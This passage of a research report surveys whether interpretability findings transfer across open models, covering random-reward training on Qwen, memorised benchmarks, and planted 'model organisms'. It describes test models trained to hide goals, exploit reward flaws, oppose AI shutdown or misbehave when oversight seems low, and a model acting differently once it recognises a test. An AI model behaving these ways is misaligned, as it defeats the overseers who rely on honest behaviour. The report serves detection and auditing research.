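Individual neurons match much less often. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each one and, for every neuron in the first model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most closely. Among so many neurons, some will correlate well by chance, so they averaged these best correlations and subtracted the average best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above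 0.5. For example, a neuron that averages 0.75 with its best matches and 0.20 with the best-matching mixtures is universal, because the difference is 0.55.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, just over 1%, passed the threshold for counting as shared between models. In GPT-2 small 4.16% passed, and in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters 1.26% did. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, but they compared models with the same design and training data, which made matches more likely. Models from different families probably have even fewer neurons in common.

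The neurons that recur are usually easy to describe. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another when the text is about medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons appear early and that more than 80% still recur across the models at later checkpoints. Removing them makes the models' predictions clearly worse, even though there are few of them.

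Seeds with a low count may still have learned the same things, because two models can hold the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and topic, and got similar results across Pythia's seeds. Agreement between the seeds' answers to test questions was about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models first did better than guessing, and fell to a moderate level by the end of training. Both outlying runs were of the largest size and had sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

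Interpretability tools can also vary with the seed. The features a sparse autoencoder finds can change from seed to seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures. If a feature is missing from a second model, a researcher should therefore check whether it also disappears when the autoencoder is retrained on the first model with a different seed.

### Larger models and longer training

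Most researchers trace circuits in a small model that has finished training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia and four simple tasks to test whether such circuits also exist in larger models and at other points in training. One was the names task from the GPT-2 circuit, in which the model had to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. In another, the model had to give a later end year for a war that began in 1732.

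One study traced circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A program estimated how much each connection in a model affected the answer, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Except for the smallest models, most sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training. On a task that required picking the right name, the attention heads that copy that name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training.

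Individual heads kept changing function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Yet the steps of the algorithm for the names task stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model size they checked, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

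A report of only a head's position would therefore have been wrong about the same model a few checkpoints later. The algorithm mostly carried over, even to a model more than ten times as large. But unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model didn't use the heads that detect a repeated name directly.

Some heads even had opposite effects on the answer in GPT-2 and Pythia. These heads make a word less likely if it has already appeared and the model is about to predict it. In GPT-2 they suppress the right answer, "Mary", while in Pythia they mostly suppress "John", the name that appears twice, which helps the model answer correctly. The heads have the same function in both families but relate differently to the rest of the circuit. Someone who relied on the GPT-2 result and disabled these heads in Pythia to improve its answers would have made the answers worse.

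Tigges and colleagues looked for types of attention head already described by other researchers, so similarities were easier to find than new steps. They also acknowledge that they studied only one model family and easy tasks. Harder tasks may allow more solutions, and small models can't do them, so researchers can't trace the circuit in a small model first.

### From one family to another

One mechanism that has carried over between model families is closely tied to predicting the next token, as Trott would expect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found it in Qwen2.5, using sequences in which the right prediction depends on a hidden context that the model has to infer. Some attention heads tracked the context, and induction heads relied on them. The researchers then repeated part of the study on small models from the Gemma, Llama,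 SmolLM and Qwen3 families. They looked for both kinds of head and disabled the context-tracking heads, using randomly chosen heads as a control. The results generally held, so the match covers both function and relation, and the evidence for it includes interventions as well as correlations.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested configuration in 23 models from six families. They gave each model about 1,000 words, first in a neutral sentence and then in sentences about things such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The resulting change in a word's activations can be pictured as an arrow. The similarities among one model's arrows can be compared with the similarities among another's, even though the arrows themselves can't be compared directly across models, which may have different numbers of activations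 and arrange them differently.

Hu and colleagues used similarities between arrows in Qwen to predict arrows in Llama. For example, if Qwen's arrow for "violin" resembles its arrows for "trumpet" and "song", they predicted Llama's "violin" arrow by averaging Llama's arrows for the other words, giving more weight to "trumpet" and "song". These predictions were significantly better than chance. Models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test also resembled the reference model, Qwen2.5 32B, more closely (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker (0.31) and could be due to chance. A small but capable model may therefore be a better stand-in for a strong model than a large, weak one is, although capable models may also just have more similar training data.

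A steering direction found in one model family may not work in another. A direction is a list of numbers for one model's activations, so a researcher has to translate it or find it again in each new model. Even within a single model, Hu and colleagues found that the most common direction of change explained only 7 to 15% of the variation between words. A single steering direction therefore leaves out much of what context does to a particular word.

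Methods also need testing on several model families. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software package with thirteen methods for finding circuits. It reports tests of six of them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but validates the other seven only on GPT-2's names task. If one of those seven finds an unexpected circuit in Llama, the user can't tell whether Llama differs from GPT-2 or the method works badly on Llama.

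Published failures are harder to find. In one, most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not reliably show emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Failures are probably underreported, because a team whose circuit doesn't appear in Gemma can leave Gemma out of the paper.

### Random rewards and Qwen

The most thoroughly studied case of a finding failing to carry over from one model to another comes not from safety research but from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training models to reason. A model writes several answers to a mathematics question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

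In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with increasingly poor substitutes for the correct rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
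| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. With Llama 3 and OLMo 2, random and incorrect rewards improved scores only a little or lowered them.

Shao and colleagues found that part of the reason is how Qwen2.5-Math answers questions. Before the extra training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than answers without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making each answer begin with a statement that it would use Python raised the score by 15 points without any extra training. The same opening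 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points.

Researchers have disagreed about why random rewards should strengthen anything. The training algorithm scores each answer relative to others for the same question, so random rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. But it also limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, which is called clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at 10% has limits of 8% and 12%. The algorithm stops applying rewards to a token above its upper limit, and stops applying penalties to one below its lower limit. A token that starts at 90% can fall below its lower limit of 72% but can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping can block penalties on it but not rewards, and can therefore only raise its probability.

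Clipping would strengthen whatever the model is already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, scores no longer rose reliably but drifted up or down by chance. In June 2025 they still called the mechanism an open question, but in their February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation.

### Memorised questions, or a good fit?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) suggested a rival explanation, that Qwen may have been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8% and 2.4% of cases. In one example, a Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, about powers of 2,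 and answered it correctly, while Llama invented a different question about divisors.

Neither model could complete any questions from a test released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards did not reliably help. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, and they suggest that random rewards mainly made it recall those answers more often.

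A month later Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argued that memorisation isn't necessary. In their view, random rewards help when a model already has the ability to do a task but doesn't use it reliably. They measured this by the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of ten, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but a set of five includes a correct answer with probability 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Such a model has a lot to gain from training that merely makes its better habits more frequent.

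One study compared a general Qwen model with Llama on mathematics and logic puzzles. Neither model could complete the puzzle questions from memory, but both had a good chance of solving the "operation" puzzles within several attempts.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After random rewards | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
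| Operation puzzles | 27.2% | 53.6% | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Cipher puzzles | 4.8% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 4.4% |

Random rewards improved both models' scores on the operation puzzles, where memorisation can't explain the gain. On the cipher puzzles, where neither model did well, both scores fell. Part of the gain on the operation puzzles may have come from learning to format answers properly, since rewarding only the format raised Qwen's score on them by 10 points.

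Some of the gain may also reflect low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that Shao's team and others measured improvement against incorrect baselines. Shao's team report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. This suggests that the original score of 49.4% understated what the model could do.

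### What researchers found inside the models

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined a Qwen model that Shao's team had trained with bad rewards. During training, the model gave higher probability to the right MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Yan's team copied activations from the trained model into the original and traced the recall of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20, with later layers adapting to the result. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered the score on questions the team believed had leaked.

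Llama did not show this pattern. A newer model, Qwen3 8B, had also memorised test questions, but Llama and OLMo had not. The mechanism in Qwen2.5 therefore seems specific to its training history. However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. For some of these questions, the model may only have learned to answer in the right format.

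Experiments on OLMo 2 then provided evidence that memory doesn't explain everything. The model's developers have published checkpoints from the main stage of training and from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained these checkpoints with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The rewards did little for checkpoints from the main stage, but some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints improved enormously.

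To find out why, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of the main stage and one from just after mid-training began. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, although in one of those runs the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%. These results also count against *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which, by Mao and colleagues' account, rejects clipping as the explanation and attributes the gains to the quality of a model's answers. The two checkpoints gained different amounts from identical answers, so something else about the model must matter too.

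Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, but never rose above 23% without it. Training on random tokens could apparently bring out an ability the model already had, as long as the prompt indicated which one.

These explanations are compatible. Memorisation probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and Qwen's useful tendency to write code probably accounts for some of the rest. But random rewards can also improve Llama on certain puzzles and OLMo 2 on new arithmetic problems, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. It depends on the model, how far it has been trained, the task and the prompt.

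### How relying on Qwen could mislead a field

By mid-2025 Qwen was the usual choice for this kind of research, and Shao and colleagues cite about ten recent papers whose conclusions relied mainly on it. They retested two of the proposed methods. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on other models. If researchers had tested only on Qwen, they could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct answers, and then looked for rewards that took even less effort to produce.

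More experiments on Qwen would not necessarily have corrected this. Repeating the reinforcement learning with a different seed would have started from a model that had memorised the same questions. Testing another size of Qwen would have helped little, because models from the same family mostly responded alike. Results from the standard species in biology can mislead in the same way when they agree because of a trait the species all share.

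Llama, which has only open weights, was enough to reveal the difference between model families, but OLMo 2 was more useful for explaining it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues could only infer from Qwen's completions that its secret training text contained the test. OLMo's training text is public, and its checkpoints let Mao and colleagues find the stage at which random rewards began to work. Their finding also corrected the opposite mistake, since someone who had seen only the flat results for OLMo 2 in 2025 might have concluded that random rewards never help it.

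Researchers could also have caught the problem on Qwen alone with a better control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that anyone testing a new reward also train the model with a meaningless one. If both produce similar gains, the new reward accounts for little of the improvement.

### Which claims need a second model

A useful rule is to vary whatever the claim generalises over.

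| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| This head in this copy of GPT-2 does this job | The same experiment, repeated on the same weights |
| This kind of training produces this behaviour, or produces it this often | Several seeds |
| Larger versions use the same mechanism | Other sizes, including one much larger |
| The mechanism forms at this point in training | Several seeds and sizes, and a family with a different training schedule |
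| Language models in general work this way | Another family, trained separately on different text |
| This training method improves models | Another family, newly written test questions and a meaningless version of the method |

The second model family should differ from the first in whatever might explain the result. A derivative of Qwen with a new name would probably have memorised the same questions. If the training text is a likely explanation, at least one of the models should be fully open. Researchers should also decide in advance which of the five kinds of correspondence they expect, because almost any two models will match in at least one of them.

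Some of these tests aren't possible yet, because the model families in use don't include large models trained with more than one random seed. A team that finds a mechanism in a 32-billion-parameter model can test for it in models of similar size from other families, but can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of design and data. Until someone repeats the training with other seeds, the team can say which models they found the mechanism in, but not how often the same training would produce it.

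## Models deliberately trained to misbehave

Researchers test tools for finding hidden faults by training a standard model to have a fault they chose. Because they know what the fault is, they can score any method for finding it. If a tool finds nothing wrong with an unmodified model such as Qwen, either the model has no hidden fault or the tool missed it. Repeating an experiment on a second model family can show that a mechanism is widespread, but it can't resolve this uncertainty about the tool.

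According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), such models are useful because when a fault arises on its own, researchers often don't know the truth about it and can't easily rule out other influences. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, builds on a 2025 experiment in which four teams examined a model without knowing what its makers had planted. Three teams discovered its hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded.

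A good test also needs a control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five test models based on Qwen3 8B, which misbehave only when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. One fails to warn users of a danger they have mentioned, and another argues against shutting down AI systems. Each is paired with a control model trained on the same questions with good answers. If a tool flags both models in a pair, it is detecting the extra training rather than the misbehaviour.

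### The 2023 argument

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed deliberately creating simple versions of the AI failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal once people use it. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about these failures. A model that was good at hiding its goal would also pass the tests meant to catch it.

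In one suggested experiment, a model's instructions tell it to say that it hates the user, but training rewards only helpful and harmless answers. A label marks every conversation as training. The researchers then change the label to deployment and see whether the hostile message comes back.

Hubinger and colleagues described a scale of realism for these models. At one end, researchers explicitly train or instruct a model to misbehave, which proves only that the model can do so. Further along, the misbehavior appears in a setup that makes it likely, then in normal training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. They planned to start by strongly encouraging the misbehavior, then gradually remove that encouragement.

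They also acknowledged that a planted fault might work differently from a natural one, so a remedy for one might fail on the other. Their answer was to produce each fault in many different ways. One reader commented on *Model organisms of misalignment* that experiments with any such help "aren't very informative" about what a model would do without it. That is a strong objection to using these models to estimate how often faults arise. It matters less for testing detection tools, provided the way researchers plant a fault doesn't make it unusually easy to find.

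### Mice with a human disease

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with mice engineered to develop human diseases. *Model validity for preclinical studies in precision medicine* (Tadenev and Burgess, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of validity, which also apply to AI models.

| Validity | In an engineered mouse | In a test model |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The symptoms look like the patient's | The model misbehaves in the way people worry about |
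| Construct | The disease has the right cause | The fault arose as it would in practice |
| Predictive | Results in the mouse hold in patients | A tool that finds the planted fault also finds natural ones |

Alzheimer's research shows that an animal can reproduce features of a disease without reliably predicting results in patients. The 5XFAD mouse carries five mutations that cause rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's. It develops protein deposits in the brain, loses nerve cells and does worse on cognitive tests, but no single patient has its combination of mutations. Tadenev and Burgess say that Alzheimer's mice have generally predicted patients' results poorly.

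*Recent Advances in the Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease* (Sasaguri, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 100 mouse lines made since 1995 by adding mutated human genes that produce too much protein. The excess protein appears in parts of the nerve cell where it doesn't belong and breaks into fragments that don't seem to accumulate in patients' brains. A drug could therefore succeed in these mice by correcting a problem that patients don't have. *Transgenic Mouse Models of Alzheimer's Disease* adds that each line's symptoms depend on its mutations, the DNA that controls the added gene and the strain of mouse, so results from different lines are hard to compare.

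Biologists responded by putting the mutations into the mouse's own gene, which then makes normal amounts of protein. This removed some of the side effects, but the new mice still have drawbacks. One line of these mice can take 18 months to become ill enough to study. A faster one has an extra mutation that makes the protein resist breakdown, so researchers can't use it to learn how the brain clears the protein away.

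Biologists did better with spinal muscular atrophy, a fatal childhood disease, because they knew its cause. Patients lack a working *SMN1* gene and survive for a time on a weaker backup, *SMN2*. Mice have no backup, so deleting their version of *SMN1* kills the embryo. Biologists deleted it and added human *SMN2*, which gave them mice with both the disease and the gene they wanted a drug to act on. Researchers tested drugs that act on *SMN2* in such mice, and one, nusinersen, became the first approved treatment.

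AI researchers are mostly in the same position as Alzheimer's researchers. They can give a model a hidden goal by training it on narrow examples, but they don't know how such a goal would arise in ordinary training.

### One trait, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a trait in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They made 61 test models from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The traits were harmless: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

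They planted each trait in several ways:

| Training material | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations in which the assistant shows the trait |
| Documents | Invented news articles, advertisements and similar texts that convey the trait |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to each question, with training favouring the one that shows the trait |
| Integrated preference pairs | OLMo's original preference training, run again with some of the data changed to favour the trait |

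They used the transcripts, documents and separate preference pairs both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, which makes seven methods when the integrated method is included. The integrated method is closest to how a trait might arise by accident, because the model learns the trait during a normal stage of training.

A model that shows its trait more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone. So the team measured how often each model showed its trait when a question invited it, and adjusted the training until models with the same trait had similar rates. Nearly all the rates ended up within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated questions, the models showed their traits 0.14% of the time on average.

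The team then tried four tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second model, which doesn't know the trait, uses its answers to guess what the trait is.
- *Steering* adds the average difference between the test model's activations and the original model's, to exaggerate whatever training changed. Another model guesses the trait from the resulting text, and a judge scores the guess from 1 to 5.
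- The *logit lens* translates the same differences into words. Its score is the total probability of the words related to the trait among the top 100.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same but corrects for the way activations change from layer to layer.

Sparse autoencoders gave too little usable signal for the main comparison.

Scores varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, and the order changed with the trait, the tool and sometimes the base model. The clearest pattern was that the integrated models usually came last or second to last with the activation oracle and with steering. The submarine trait became harder to find when the team replaced its training data with newly generated text, although the models mentioned submarines just as often.

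Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. The team retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders and got similar scores. But the tools did poorly on most of the cake models, which left less room for the scores to vary.

Adding a step caused the largest drop in how often the activation oracle identified the trait. The team had each finished test model write conversations, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on them. These "students" showed the trait about as often as their "teachers", but the oracle identified it much less often.

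| Models | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers doesn't pick up those traces.

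So a tool that seems to find a hidden trait two times in five may find it only one time in six after a change that users would never notice. This casts doubt on any published score based on a single way of making test models, but it doesn't show which score is right. A trait that is harder to find isn't necessarily more realistic, and developers are unlikely to produce a dangerous model by accident in the way the team made its student models.

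Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which should be harder to deal with than real cases, from natural ones, which show how ordinary training might go wrong. The students are useful as worst-case models. The integrated models are more plausibly natural, but the study covers only harmless traits in models with about a billion parameters, and the integrated method changes only one late stage of training.

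### Damage from the training

Training a trait into a model can also impair its other behavior. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported that most of the released test models it examined had less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and that many followed instructions less well. Some also repeated their training material. Researchers had trained several AuditBench models on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 answers from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker, often when the question had nothing to do with AI.

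In replies to the post, readers disputed how serious this was. One of AuditBench's makers wrote that the main results came from Llama models, not the Qwen models with the most visible damage. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

The leaks are harder to dismiss. In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, independent researchers described a tool they had built to pick out answers to which a test model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. Many of these answers revealed the planted trait or repeated training text. An auditor with this tool identified 73% of the AuditBench traits on average, more than with any other tool the researchers compared. The tool's inventors warn that future deceptive models would not leak this way, so a high score may be weak evidence that a tool would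 catch one.

### Three tests for a test model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check three things before relying on a test model:

1. *The trait is there.* The model shows it when it should, and not when the trigger is missing.
2. *The model's abilities are intact.* It still does well on tests of general knowledge and conversation.
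3. *Its outputs look natural.* A judge can't tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and its activations don't openly spell out the trait.

They applied these tests to 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Two of the cake models each showed their trait 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Szablewski and colleagues had checked for basic coherence, and all their directly trained models had passed.

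Wang and colleagues then made their own test models by training Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They compared *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches the model to reproduce a chosen answer, with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. DPO did less damage for all three biases, mainly because the models trained with it kept more of their medical knowledge.

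They advise against adding general conversations to the training data, which other researchers had recommended as a way to make planted traits less obvious. In all six of their comparisons, adding them made the model's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. The models had picked up the style of the added text. With one dataset, for example, 11.1% of their reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% before. Szablewski and colleagues had also found no consistent benefit from mixing. With the activation oracle, it made the trait harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

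The best results came from merging the trained model back towards the original. If W₀ is the original model's weights and W₁ the trained model's, the merged weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With q = 0.8, a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.58. One model's age bias was as strong at this setting as before merging, and fell below the required level only at q = 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as q fell. For each of the three biases, a merged model had the best combined score for abilities and naturalness among the models that still showed the bias strongly enough.

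Damage to a model doesn't always make a trait easier to find, so researchers can't treat old results as upper limits. Among the 19 OLMo models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Among the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with a race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but less in those with a gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they mean that nobody can correct an old score without testing the tool again.

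Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could train models to pass these particular tests without making the models more realistic. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Arcadia Alignment gives the same warning about its own measures.

Even good scores are limited evidence, because the tests mostly measure whether a model still resembles the original. That helps to detect side effects, but a fault that developed over the whole of training might not leave a healthy original to compare against. Merging also shrinks the change that the artificial training made but doesn't remove it. With the Alzheimer's mice, this would be like lowering the dose of the added gene, which reduces the side effects but doesn't give the disease its natural cause.

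### What a shared family adds

When researchers plant different traits in the same base model, differences in how easily tools find those traits can't come from the base. Researchers can also reuse each other's models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, studied three test models that another group had built on Qwen2.5 14B and published. Groups often release only a small file of changes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the base model.

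Fully open families are more valuable because researchers can repeat a real stage of training with a trait built into the data. Szablewski and colleagues could do this with OLMo, but nobody outside Google or Alibaba could do it with Gemma or Qwen. The team expects that traits planted at earlier stages would be even harder to find, and outsiders could also test that with OLMo, at greater cost.

But a trait planted in a shared base model is still artificial, and using a shared base can make the test easier than the real task. Most of the best scores in *The Model Organism Lottery* came from comparing the test model with a clean version, which a company checking its newest model for a fault often doesn't have. Relying on a single base is also risky, as the random-reward results on Qwen showed. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods left a trait easiest to find.

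Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several base models and several ways of planting the trait, keeping the trait equally strong in each. A tool that passed would deserve more trust than one tested on a single set of models. But researchers would still have chosen every trait and trained for it. They could instead put a plausible mistake, such as a badly designed reward, into an open training procedure and see what fault develops. That would be closer to how real faults arise, but it would give up the reason for planting faults, which is that researchers know the right answer in advance.

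## Whether work on open models helps with the strongest systems

Work on open models helps safety most when companies apply it to their strongest models or outsiders use it to check those models. In a November 2026 survey of interpretability's value to safety, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. Companies publish only part of what they do, so outsiders can't count the methods companies have taken from open research, but a few are easy to trace.

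One technique that carried over from open models is steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. Outside researchers did much of the early work on GPT-2 and Llama, and in 2025 Anthropic used the technique in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's answers often mentioned that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work influenced his thinking about how to choose research projects.

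The method carried over from open models, but the patterns themselves did not, so Anthropic had to look for the relevant activity in Claude.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Sparse autoencoders are a harder case. Researchers developed them on open models and inside companies at the same time, and many groups adopted them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. The team used the open model Gemma 2 9B and compared them with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

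A probe can use any activation, so it may rely on incidental details of its training data. In this study, for example, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in details such as whether they ended in brackets. The team thought a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on such details and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

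They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts looked dangerous but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the key words in a harmful request.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from its features. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed for the task.

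Smith and colleagues do not determine why this happened. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many concepts and the autoencoder works as designed. But they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still found the autoencoders useful for debugging, because the autoencoders had revealed the formatting differences between the two collections.

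Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting poor data. Two of the paper's five researchers also worked on the DeepMind study, so the results are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

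Probes, which academics had used for years on open models such as BERT, have reached a frontier product. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse. Its researchers first had to redesign them, because probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones.

### Fast progress in a doubtful direction

The DeepMind results came out seven months after the first Gemma Scope, whose free tools made sparse autoencoders easier to study. The team started from the Gemma Scope autoencoders in its own test, so shared models and tools sped up both the investment in sparse autoencoders and the discovery of their weaknesses.

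A count of papers would treat all this work as a gain. If Gemma Scope led to a hundred extra papers on a method that simple probes can beat, the comparison of Gemma and Qwen papers proposed earlier would show a large benefit, even though safety might hardly have improved. Free tools can also keep people working on a method after its makers have lost confidence in it. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the disappointing results, hoping others would find it useful. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that ARENA, a training course for safety researchers, would switch its exercises to the new tools, so newcomers will probably keep learning the method for some time.

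Some of the work on sparse autoencoders has been useful. OpenAI used one to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool and presented a new variety. The doubts are mainly about how much of a small field's time they deserved.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the detour began earlier, with an image recogniser called InceptionV1. Early researchers found that some of its neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, and later built sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to design problems in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret,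 compared with 99 to 100% in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, that used later design improvements.

If this is right, a peculiarity of the field's first standard model misled researchers for years, as the laboratory mutation in N2 worms misled some biologists. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that individual neurons in language models can also be described briefly and predicted. But that study comes from the same company, and Cammarata calls the larger argument a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

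### Turning activations into text

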